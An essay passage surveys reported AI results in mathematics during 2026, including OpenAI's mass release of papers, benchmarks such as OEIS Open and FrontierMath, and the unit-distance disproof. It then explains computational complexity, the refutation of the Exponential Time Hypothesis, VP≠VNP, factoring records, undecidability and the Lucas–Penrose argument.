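The largest count comes from OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which included the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, sorted into 372 families of related results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was one of the few exceptions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of its chatbot.

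Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%, but this is rough because problems and families are different units. A family may contain a main result, alternative proofs of it and some of its consequences. The true rate is higher if one family answers two of the 4,000 questions, and lower if a consequence that nobody asked about has its own family. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the papers are those OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems that the count leaves out.

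The rate also depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released data on which ones the model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues cite a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. An easier set of problems could explain the difference, but outsiders can't check this without the problem lists.

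Hindustan Times counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, about a third of the total. By 10 October Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and OpenAI had promised to add more as it obtained them. Human readers have to find any mistakes in the remaining papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first case, in which a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the newsletter thezvi (2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs within four days. Together these cases affect about 2% of the papers, but four days is a short time to read 722 papers, many of them over 100 pages long.

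Leech and colleagues guess that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens, so a success costs $100 to $1,000. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it ran for 12,000 hours, which is about 32 hours and roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per family. The whole evaluation would then have cost at most $4 million, less than the Navier–Stokes proof alone at public prices.

Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the statement of the Riemann proof, told Scientific American that people should not rely on the claim about single prompts until they could use the model to repeat the results themselves. Extra help from people or other agents would not make the proofs less correct, but it would mean the cost estimates were too low.

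### Tests with a fixed list of problems

A benchmark avoids some of these difficulties by fixing the problems and the budget before anyone runs a model. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number sequences and the patterns people have noticed in them. Tsoukalas and colleagues had already translated these conjectures into Lean to test AlphaProof Nexus. A model succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures can be solved too.

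Adamczewski gave the models simple tools. They could run commands, edit text and check their remaining budget, and they had Lean and some algebra software but no internet connection. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $50.

| System | Conjectures solved | Average cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
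| AlphaProof Nexus (earlier test) | 9% | about $10 |

These costs again exclude failures. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 conjectures and failed on 345, usually stopping because the money had run out. If every failure used the full $50, the average cost per solution, including failures, was about $127.

With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well. Spending ten times as much added roughly ten percentage points to a model's score, and Adamczewski saw no clear sign of a plateau. A library of 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, and neither did a more elaborate program that let the model keep notes and delegate work to copies of itself.

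DeepMind's researchers had told a model to choose conjectures that were interesting but not famous, and Adamczewski thinks most had received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For almost half, the sequence's entry in the encyclopedia lists no links or references. Many of these conjectures may have stayed open because nobody had spent a week on them, so the results don't show that AI can solve nearly half of all open problems for $200 each.

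Results were very different on problems that an expert had chosen for their difficulty. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's open problems, picked 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026 for *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). With $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems have known answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

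Epoch AI, the research group behind both FrontierMath tests, also runs FrontierMath Open Problems, a set of 50 problems from working mathematicians. Each mathematician supplies a program that can check an answer, such as a graph or a polynomial. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says mathematicians also help rank the problems by significance. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first solution in March 2026, to a problem ranked "moderately interesting". Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve it at least some of the time. A second solution had followed by early August, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

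Two solutions out of 50 is 4%, but a perfect score may be impossible because some problems may ask for an object that doesn't exist. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. In July, Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs might not have recognised a correct answer.

### Problems that people had just solved

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on problems from the contributors' own research that they have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. Each problem therefore has a known answer that a model can't have read. The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial, and OpenAI estimated that its model had solved at least five of the ten problems.

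In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves so that nobody could give them hints. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built on public models. Each system received ten problems and had 24 hours. The organisers had first tried the problems on several weaker models, with a half-hour limit, and those models solved none. About 30 experts then judged 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

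Four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed only minor changes. One system alone should be expected to solve fewer. For two more problems, the best attempt had a promising approach but needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

The referees reported that the solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. They also reported that the systems did best when a problem resembled something already published. Three systems solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a similar question, and several solutions copied the contributor's terms and labels without citing the paper. But one system solved a problem about equations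 with random terms using an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. The university teams' additions could improve the underlying models' solutions, at substantial extra cost.

### The unit-distance problem

The geometry result that prompted Marcus's complaint is a good case for examining what a model's advantage consists of. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1. Some longer distances occur even more often, and Erdős chose the right one and shrank the grid to match, obtaining a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than *n*.

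He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More exactly, for any fixed δ above zero, no arrangement of *n* points would have as many as *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs once *n* was large enough. As OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May, a model disproved this by constructing arrangements that, for some fixed δ above zero, have at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs for infinitely many *n*. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014.

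The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and therefore more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it used tools that algebraic number theorists knew but did not expect to be useful for a question about points in a plane.

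OpenAI had been running the model, which had no special training in mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. Bloom, who read its full output, attributed the success to "superhuman levels of patience" combined with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. Most people who worked on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it, whereas the model kept searching for a counterexample, which a person might have thought a waste of time. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". The number theorist Arul Shankar went further and credited the model with "original ingenious ideas".

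The computer scientist Cal Newport was more sceptical in an email that Marcus published. He thought the model had systematically applied existing techniques, and compared it to design software, which lets architects attempt more complicated buildings but is not a better architect than they are. He suspected that the model was extremely expensive to run, and expected the field's future to lie in smaller, specialised models inside more powerful supporting programs. He also warned against drawing conclusions about other subjects from success in mathematics and coding. Marcus added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much the result had cost or how many prompts had failed.

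Bloom's judgement soon looked too cautious. The Decoder reports that within a week, people had adapted the proof's technique to disprove another major conjecture. By August, OpenAI listed five papers that built on the result. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues showed that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. The model's use of number theory had given mathematicians a method for other problems.

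### Ten results for $2,000

Newport's guess about cost looked wrong by 1 August, when OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of Astra. One gives a new limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Another answers a central question in its field by constructing a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that simpler ones cannot approximate in a certain way.

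Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, however, gives roughly $2,000 as the price of all the tokens needed to solve "these problems", meaning all ten together, which is an average of $200 each. The estimate uses GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because Astra was not yet on sale. It excludes turning the arguments into papers, which people did with the model's help, and writing the Lean proofs.

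It also leaves out the failures. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. Brown added that it had not spent much on any of them and could go much further. Five weeks later, it did so on Navier–Stokes.

Levent Alpöge then ran an experiment that OpenAI had not. He gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, an already available model, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. Marcus mocked OpenAI for having had no control group, which was a fair objection. The experiment shows that some of the ten results did not require a new model. However, Alpöge knew that a model could solve all ten problems, and in August nobody could have picked them out of a list of thousands.

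Experts found less novelty in the proofs than they had first thought. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the result on packing balls depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI had not credited. The key step in the proof about the non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called that proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

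The computer scientist Henry Yuen had a similar experience with a result about how quickly players' chance of winning a quantum game falls when they must win many copies of it at once. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016 and always meant to return to it. A month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it made little progress. Astra's proof began where his paper had stopped, then used techniques that he thought specialists in two other fields probably knew between them. A mathematician would have needed to know all three literatures or to have met the right colleagues.

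Persistence and breadth therefore explain a large part of these results, but models do not always persist unless prompted to. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a July prompt that had the model divide the work among as many as 64 agents. Sutherland said most of that prompt was meant to get the model to put in the necessary effort. OpenAI's October prompt told the model to solve the problem even if the problem was "open".

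Whether a new combination of known ideas counts as a new idea depends partly on definition, since human mathematicians also build on what they have read. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is hard to classify. Leech and colleagues note that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible, which sounds modest. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of the result that did not also prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Only 21% of the results in the October release are counterexamples, so the release was not mainly a search for odd examples. Finding a connection between known methods takes more than ordinary patience if experts have looked for it for decades.

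A model could do all this and still be poor at inventing theories or asking good questions. None of these tests measures those abilities, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would.

### Computation, models and the choice of problem

OEIS Open gives the best comparison between spending more and using a better model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21 percentage points higher than AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost per solution. If each tenfold increase in spending adds ten points, closing that gap through spending alone would take more than a hundred times the budget. AlphaProof Nexus scored lower despite having the more elaborate search program, the opposite of what Newport's forecast would suggest, but its language model was about three months older. The next generation of models improved the score by only a few points, so a new model does not always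 bring such a large gain.

The choice of problem mattered even more. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a sample of little-known conjectures for up to $200 each. GPT-6 Astra, a later model with a larger budget, solved 3% of the problems Bloom selected. His list was unusually hard because it left out every Erdős problem that AI or people had already solved. A success rate of 3%, 10% or 44% therefore depends as much on how the problems were chosen as on the model.

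A problem's fame and age are poor predictors of whether a model can solve it. A mathematician quoted by Scientific American in July suspected that some problems seem hard mainly because their reputation keeps people away, and expected models to find easy solutions to more of them. The unit-distance conjecture fits this view. It was nearly 80 years old and among the best-known questions in its field, yet a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not aimed specifically at it resolved it. GPT-6 Astra, however, failed on 66 of the 68 problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it.

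Nobody can reliably predict which problems AI will solve, so it makes sense to try many of them, and a low success rate is affordable if each attempt is cheap. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 68 of Bloom's problems cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 for each of the two it solved. Lean rejected the failed proofs, so no mathematician had to read them.

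## How difficulty grows with the number of variables

A conjecture is a single question, but many other problems come in every size, and computer scientists have a theory of how the work needed to solve them grows with size. They measure a problem's worst-case difficulty, which is the number of steps the best method needs on the hardest inputs of a given size. This minimum applies to every program on an ordinary computer, including AI models, however much they are trained.

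### Easy to check, hard to solve

The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of *n* on/off switches satisfies every rule in a list. Each rule involves at most three switches, for example "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on".

Checking a proposed setting is quick, because a computer only has to read the rules once. This puts 3-SAT in the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time, all of which are also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same or, in the words of Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the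 Limits of Knowledge* (2023), whether there is a "secret shortcut" for problems that look extremely difficult.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a computer can quickly turn any question in NP into a question about switches and rules. One example is whether the regions of a map can each be coloured red, green or blue so that neighbouring regions differ. Each region gets three switches, one per colour, and a rule that at least one of them is on. For each border and each colour, another rule requires at least one of the two neighbours to have that colour's switch off. A map with 50 regions and 120 borders becomes a puzzle with 150 switches and 410 rules, and any solution of the puzzle gives a valid colouring.

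A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems with this property are called NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Many problems in scheduling, packing and route planning are NP-hard too.

### What a thousand times more computation buys

A thousand times more computation lets exhaustive search handle only about ten more switches. Faster methods for 3-SAT have existed for decades. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) gives the record in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ steps, so each new switch multiplies the work by about 1.307 instead of 2. For 100 switches, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰.

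The table shows what a thousandfold increase in computation would do for someone who can just manage 100 variables.

| Steps needed for *n* variables | Largest manageable problem afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 110 variables |
| 1.307ⁿ | 126 variables |
| *n*³ | 1,000 variables |
| *n*² | about 3,160 variables |

At 100 switches, moving from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ reduces the number of steps by a factor of about three billion billion, far more than any plausible increase in computing power could offset. But the growth is still exponential. At 300 switches, the better method could need about 8 × 10³⁴ steps, which would take more than two billion years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second.

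### Why solvers cope with much larger puzzles

Engineers nevertheless solve puzzles with far more than 300 switches. According to lecture notes from MIT, solvers often handle practical cases very efficiently, although some still take exponential time. Whether a case is easy or hard depends on how the rules connect the switches.

If a million on/off switches sit in a row and each rule involves only three neighbouring switches, a program can find out whether any setting satisfies all the rules in about eight million checks. It works along the row, recording which of the four settings of the last two switches are still possible, and tries each new switch on and off with each of those four. It doesn't have to search all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations because a choice at one end of the row affects the other end only through the switches in between.

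Splitting a puzzle helps for the same reason. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the example of 100 switches in two groups of 50, with no rule involving both groups. A program can search each group separately, so it has 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Chip designs have some of this structure, since most parts of a chip connect directly to only a few others.

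Random rules usually connect the switches so densely that any division into two large groups leaves many rules involving switches from both. Difficulty also depends on the number of rules per switch. A random puzzle with few rules per switch usually has many solutions, while a solver soon runs into contradictions when there are many rules. The hardest random puzzles have about 4.26 rules per switch, close to the point where solutions stop existing.

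AI may therefore solve the cases people care about even when the general problem is NP-hard. Protein folding is NP-hard in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins in seconds. Natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, so those in living cells are probably far from the hardest cases. A learned model can exploit such regularities even if nobody knows how to describe them, but it has no advantage on problems that lack them.

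### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 1.307 record came after many smaller improvements. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements could never get below some number greater than 1, so solving 3-SAT would always take exponential time. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), became a standard assumption. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* cites Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers relied on it.

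On 16 October 2026 a model at OpenAI and another at Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis. The companies published the results ten days later, with proofs in Lean. Root.cz notes that Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time limit than the one in OpenAI's paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. The new methods are subexponential, which means that the work grows more slowly than every exponential function of *n*. If the number of rules per switch stays below some fixed limit, the number of steps is at most about

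2 to the power *C* × *n* / √(ln *n*),

where *C* is a fixed number. For exhaustive search the exponent is simply *n*. Since √(ln *n*) grows without limit, the new exponent eventually falls below any given fraction of *n*. Without the limit on rules, the exponent has an extra factor of ln ln *n*, which grows too slowly to spoil this.

Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a puzzle. It has three switches, A, B and C, and two rules, "A or B is on" and "B or C is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but a program can't count the solutions for each rule separately because both involve B. The method treats "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and replaces B in the second rule with the blend (1 − *T*) × B + *T* × C, where *T* is a number it can vary.

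For each setting, the method gives each rule a score and multiplies the scores. The score for "A or B" is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), which is 1 if the setting satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The same formula works for blends. Adding up the products over all eight settings gives 5 − 2*T*. When *T* is 0, this is the true count, 5. When *T* is 1, the second rule involves only C, so the two rules can be counted separately. Three settings of A and B satisfy the first rule and one setting of C satisfies the second, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total changes with *T* along a straight line, a program given the total's value and slope at *T* = 1 can calculate its value at *T* = 0 and recover the 5.

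In a large puzzle, the line becomes a curve, and the program needs its height and rates of change at many values of *T*. Calculating the rates of change takes a lot of computation, and each split leaves some connections that need extra work. OpenAI's paper proves its best limit with a second method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables.

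### A better method that nobody can use

Geekweek reports that the new approach overtakes exhaustive search for puzzles with at least 10 million switches. The exponent in the formula above is smaller than *n* only when *n* exceeds *e* to the power *C*², so a break-even point near 10 million would require *C* to be about 4. OpenAI's paper does not give a value for *C*, but Dias and Lima calculated from its proof that *C* is about 600,000 for the hardest random puzzles. With that value, the proof guarantees a saving only when the number of switches has more than 500 billion binary digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

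Anthropic's method has the same problem. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that it outperforms the best earlier methods for 3-SAT in general only with at least 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables. Several improvements lower the exponent to 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also proves that the known way of building such algorithms can't beat the earlier methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however well someone tunes it, so useful gains would need another new idea.

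The refutation mattered more for theory. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) found that most results that assume ETH survive almost unchanged if it is replaced with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no method for 3-SAT can have a running time whose exponent is *n* raised to a power below 1, such as *n*⁰·⁹ or even *n*⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms don't violate this, because √(ln *n*) grows more slowly than any positive power of *n*.

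One example is finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network once. ETH implied that no method could have an exponent growing more slowly than √*n*, and the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of *n*⁰·⁴⁹. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), some other problems gain a subexponential method, including finding the largest group of people in which no two know each other. The gain does not obviously extend to problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network.

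The Standard (2026) interviewed three experts who were organising a review of the proofs. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for most people and saw no present threat to security, but thought extensions of the result might one day require stronger encryption.

### Slightly smaller exponents

AI has also lowered limits for problems inside P. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Trying every triple takes roughly *n*³ steps, but a simple method takes about *n*². A program sorts the list, then for each number moves two markers inwards from the ends to look for the other two. If the sum of the three numbers is too large, it moves the upper marker down, and if the sum is too small, it moves the lower one up.

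The shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* towns on a road map. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps because it tries each town as a stopover between each pair of others. Researchers had long conjectured that no method could solve 3SUM with an exponent below 2 or shortest paths with an exponent below 3, and had used these conjectures to argue that many other problems were hard.

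Aaronson reports that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman refuted both conjectures on 5 October 2026, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. If each step takes as long as before, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the work on a list of a million numbers, and it halves the work only when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers, called matrices, grows at best as their width to the power of exactly 2.25. Doubling the width then multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with eight for the method taught in school. Most of the arithmetic inside an AI model is matrix multiplication, so a method that ran well on real chips could make AI cheaper.

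### Limits that AI has proved

Unlike these results, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture established that some problems are hard. One such problem involves a set of clocks, each with *p* hours, and a list of statements such as "clock 7 is three hours ahead of clock 2". If all the statements can be true together, the puzzle is easy, because setting one clock to any hour determines every clock that the statements link to it. If the best possible setting makes only 99% of the statements true, following a false statement sets the next clocks wrong, and nothing marks which statements are false. The theorem implies that finding a setting that makes even 1% of them true is then NP-hard, if *p* is large enough.

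This matters because people often deal with NP-hard problems by accepting an answer close to the best. One such problem is dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A random division separates half the pairs on average. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The Unique Games result makes it NP-hard to guarantee any higher percentage, and it has similar consequences for many other problems. A learned model might still do better on typical cases, because the limit applies only to guarantees that cover every case.

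NP-hardness proves that a problem is slow to solve only if P and NP are different. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the fall of ETH makes it more important to prove limits without such assumptions. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-produced proofs of one such limit, VP ≠ VNP.

The theorem concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with first row *a*, *b* and second row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, then the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

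According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the determinant and the permanent of a 13-by-13 matrix each have more than six billion terms. A computer needs fewer than 2,200 multiplications for the determinant, because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, and the computer can do this repeatedly to turn most of the entries into zeros. The same operation changes the permanent, so the shortcut doesn't work for it. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the two proofs confirm this. If a method uses only additions and multiplications, the number of steps it needs for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's width.

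Progress had been slow until then. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) describes a celebrated 2021 result, in which three researchers proved a limit for calculations that alternate between addition and multiplication in a restricted pattern. In August 2026, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* singled out an AI proof that the permanent needs at least about *n*² log log *n* steps. A matrix has *n*² entries, so this bound was barely above the time needed to read them. The full theorem followed within months.

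### P versus NP

P versus NP was still unsolved in early December 2026. Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is its algebraic counterpart, but a program for 3-SAT has more freedom than that conjecture allows. The program can compare values and choose its next step accordingly, and it only has to be right when every variable is 0 or 1. Anthropic's paper says that it does not resolve P versus NP.

In October, Aaronson took comfort that OpenAI's 372 results did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying". By late November, according to Root.cz, he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. Root.cz adds that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which generalise matrices, and presents this as evidence that AI is building general tools as well as solving separate problems. Varun Kanade of Oxford was more cautious in РБК-Україна's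 *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. He thought that VP ≠ VNP might bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that solving it would probably require new approaches.

A proof of P ≠ NP would mean that no AI could solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time. It wouldn't show that the work has to grow exponentially, and well-structured cases would stay as easy as they are now. A proof of P = NP might also change little in practice if the polynomial-time method took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps.

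If the method were fast in practice, however, it would transform mathematics. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million symbols is also a question in NP, because a computer can quickly check such a proof. Finding a proof would then be nearly as easy as checking it, and mathematicians would no longer need a model to guess promising steps.

### Better methods and more machines

Recent factoring records show what more machines can do when nobody has found a better method. Factoring means finding the prime numbers whose product is a given number. RSA encryption is secure only if this is hard for very large numbers. The problem is in NP, because anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but few experts believe it is NP-hard.

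PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports two records from September 2026. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's AI agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on otherwise idle machines, but did not invent a new way of factoring.

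This worked because the best published method, the number field sieve, already makes the difficulty grow slowly. The usual estimate of its work for a number *N* is

*e* to the power 1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3).

By this formula, going from 829 to 896 bits takes between six and seven times as much work. Trying every possible factor up to the square root of *N* would take about 12 billion times as much work for the same increase. With the sieve, going from 896 to 1,024 bits takes about 30 times more work, which a large data centre could do. Weis therefore warned that many organisations with enough graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

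The 3-SAT result improved the long-run growth rate but did not speed up the solution of any puzzle small enough to write down. The agents that worked on factoring broke two practical records without changing the growth rate. A program can spend days working on software that people understand well but have not had time to adapt. Extra machines then bring a large gain only if the method keeps growth slow, as the sieve does.

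### Questions no program can settle

Exhaustive search always solves a 3-SAT puzzle eventually, because the number of settings is finite. For some other problems, no method always works, even with unlimited time and memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will stop or run for ever.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, Judge, existed, someone could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary would take the text of any program and use Judge to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary would then run forever if Judge's output was "stops", and stop if it was "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, Judge's output about it is wrong in either case, so Judge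 cannot exist.

If a program stops, running it will eventually confirm that. But a program that is still running after a billion years might stop a second later. A person or an AI can sometimes prove that a particular program runs for ever, but no single method can prove this for every program that never stops.

Gödel's theorem, that some statements can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms, is closely related to the halting problem. Suppose a set of true axioms could settle, for every program, whether it stops. A computer could then go through all proofs in order of length and check each one until it found the answer. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so there can be no such axioms. The same argument applies to Lean, because a computer can list and check Lean proofs.

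The Busy Beaver numbers show how soon difficulty appears as a problem grows. They are defined using Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of states. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before stopping when started on a blank tape, leaving out machines that never stop. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. Aaronson reports that Jeffrey Ketchersid used Claude agents to show that BB(10) is greater than Graham's number, which is too big to write out in the observable universe.

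ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot determine BB(*n*) for some values of *n*. Aaronson and Adam Yedidia proved this for *n* = 8,000 in 2016. Later work lowered the figure to 393, and in October 2026 Ketchersid and the agents lowered it to 335. By 19 October Elliot Glazer had lowered it to 230, in what Aaronson describes as a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements.

Proofs of this kind use a machine that goes through the consequences of ZFC and stops only if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(230), it could also prove that such a machine with 230 states never stops, by running it for BB(230) steps and finding it still running. This would prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. BB(230) is a definite whole number, but the axioms are too weak to prove which one, so no search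 for proofs from them can establish its value.

### Whether people escape the limit

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that these limits apply to machines but not to people. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they are right, people can do some mathematics that no computer program could.

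Suppose everything a mathematician could ever prove is the output of a machine that follows some formal system F. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, so F does not cover everything the mathematician can prove. The same argument works against any other system, so Lucas concluded that no machine could match a human mind. Penrose inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

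Hilary Putnam had already identified the weak step in 1960. The mathematician has proved only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove the same conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. A system covering everything a person could ever prove would be enormously complicated, and people are often wrong about whether much simpler systems are consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

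Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they could establish beyond doubt. He also offered a second version, in which a person supposes "I am F", therefore trusts F, and derives a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that the person's own reasoning is certain to be sound. That assumption can produce a contradiction by itself, whether or not the person is a machine.

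Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning leaves open another possibility, that people are machines but cannot work out which ones. Gödel was also more cautious than Lucas. He held that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical questions that people can never settle. He favoured the first option but did not claim to have proved it.

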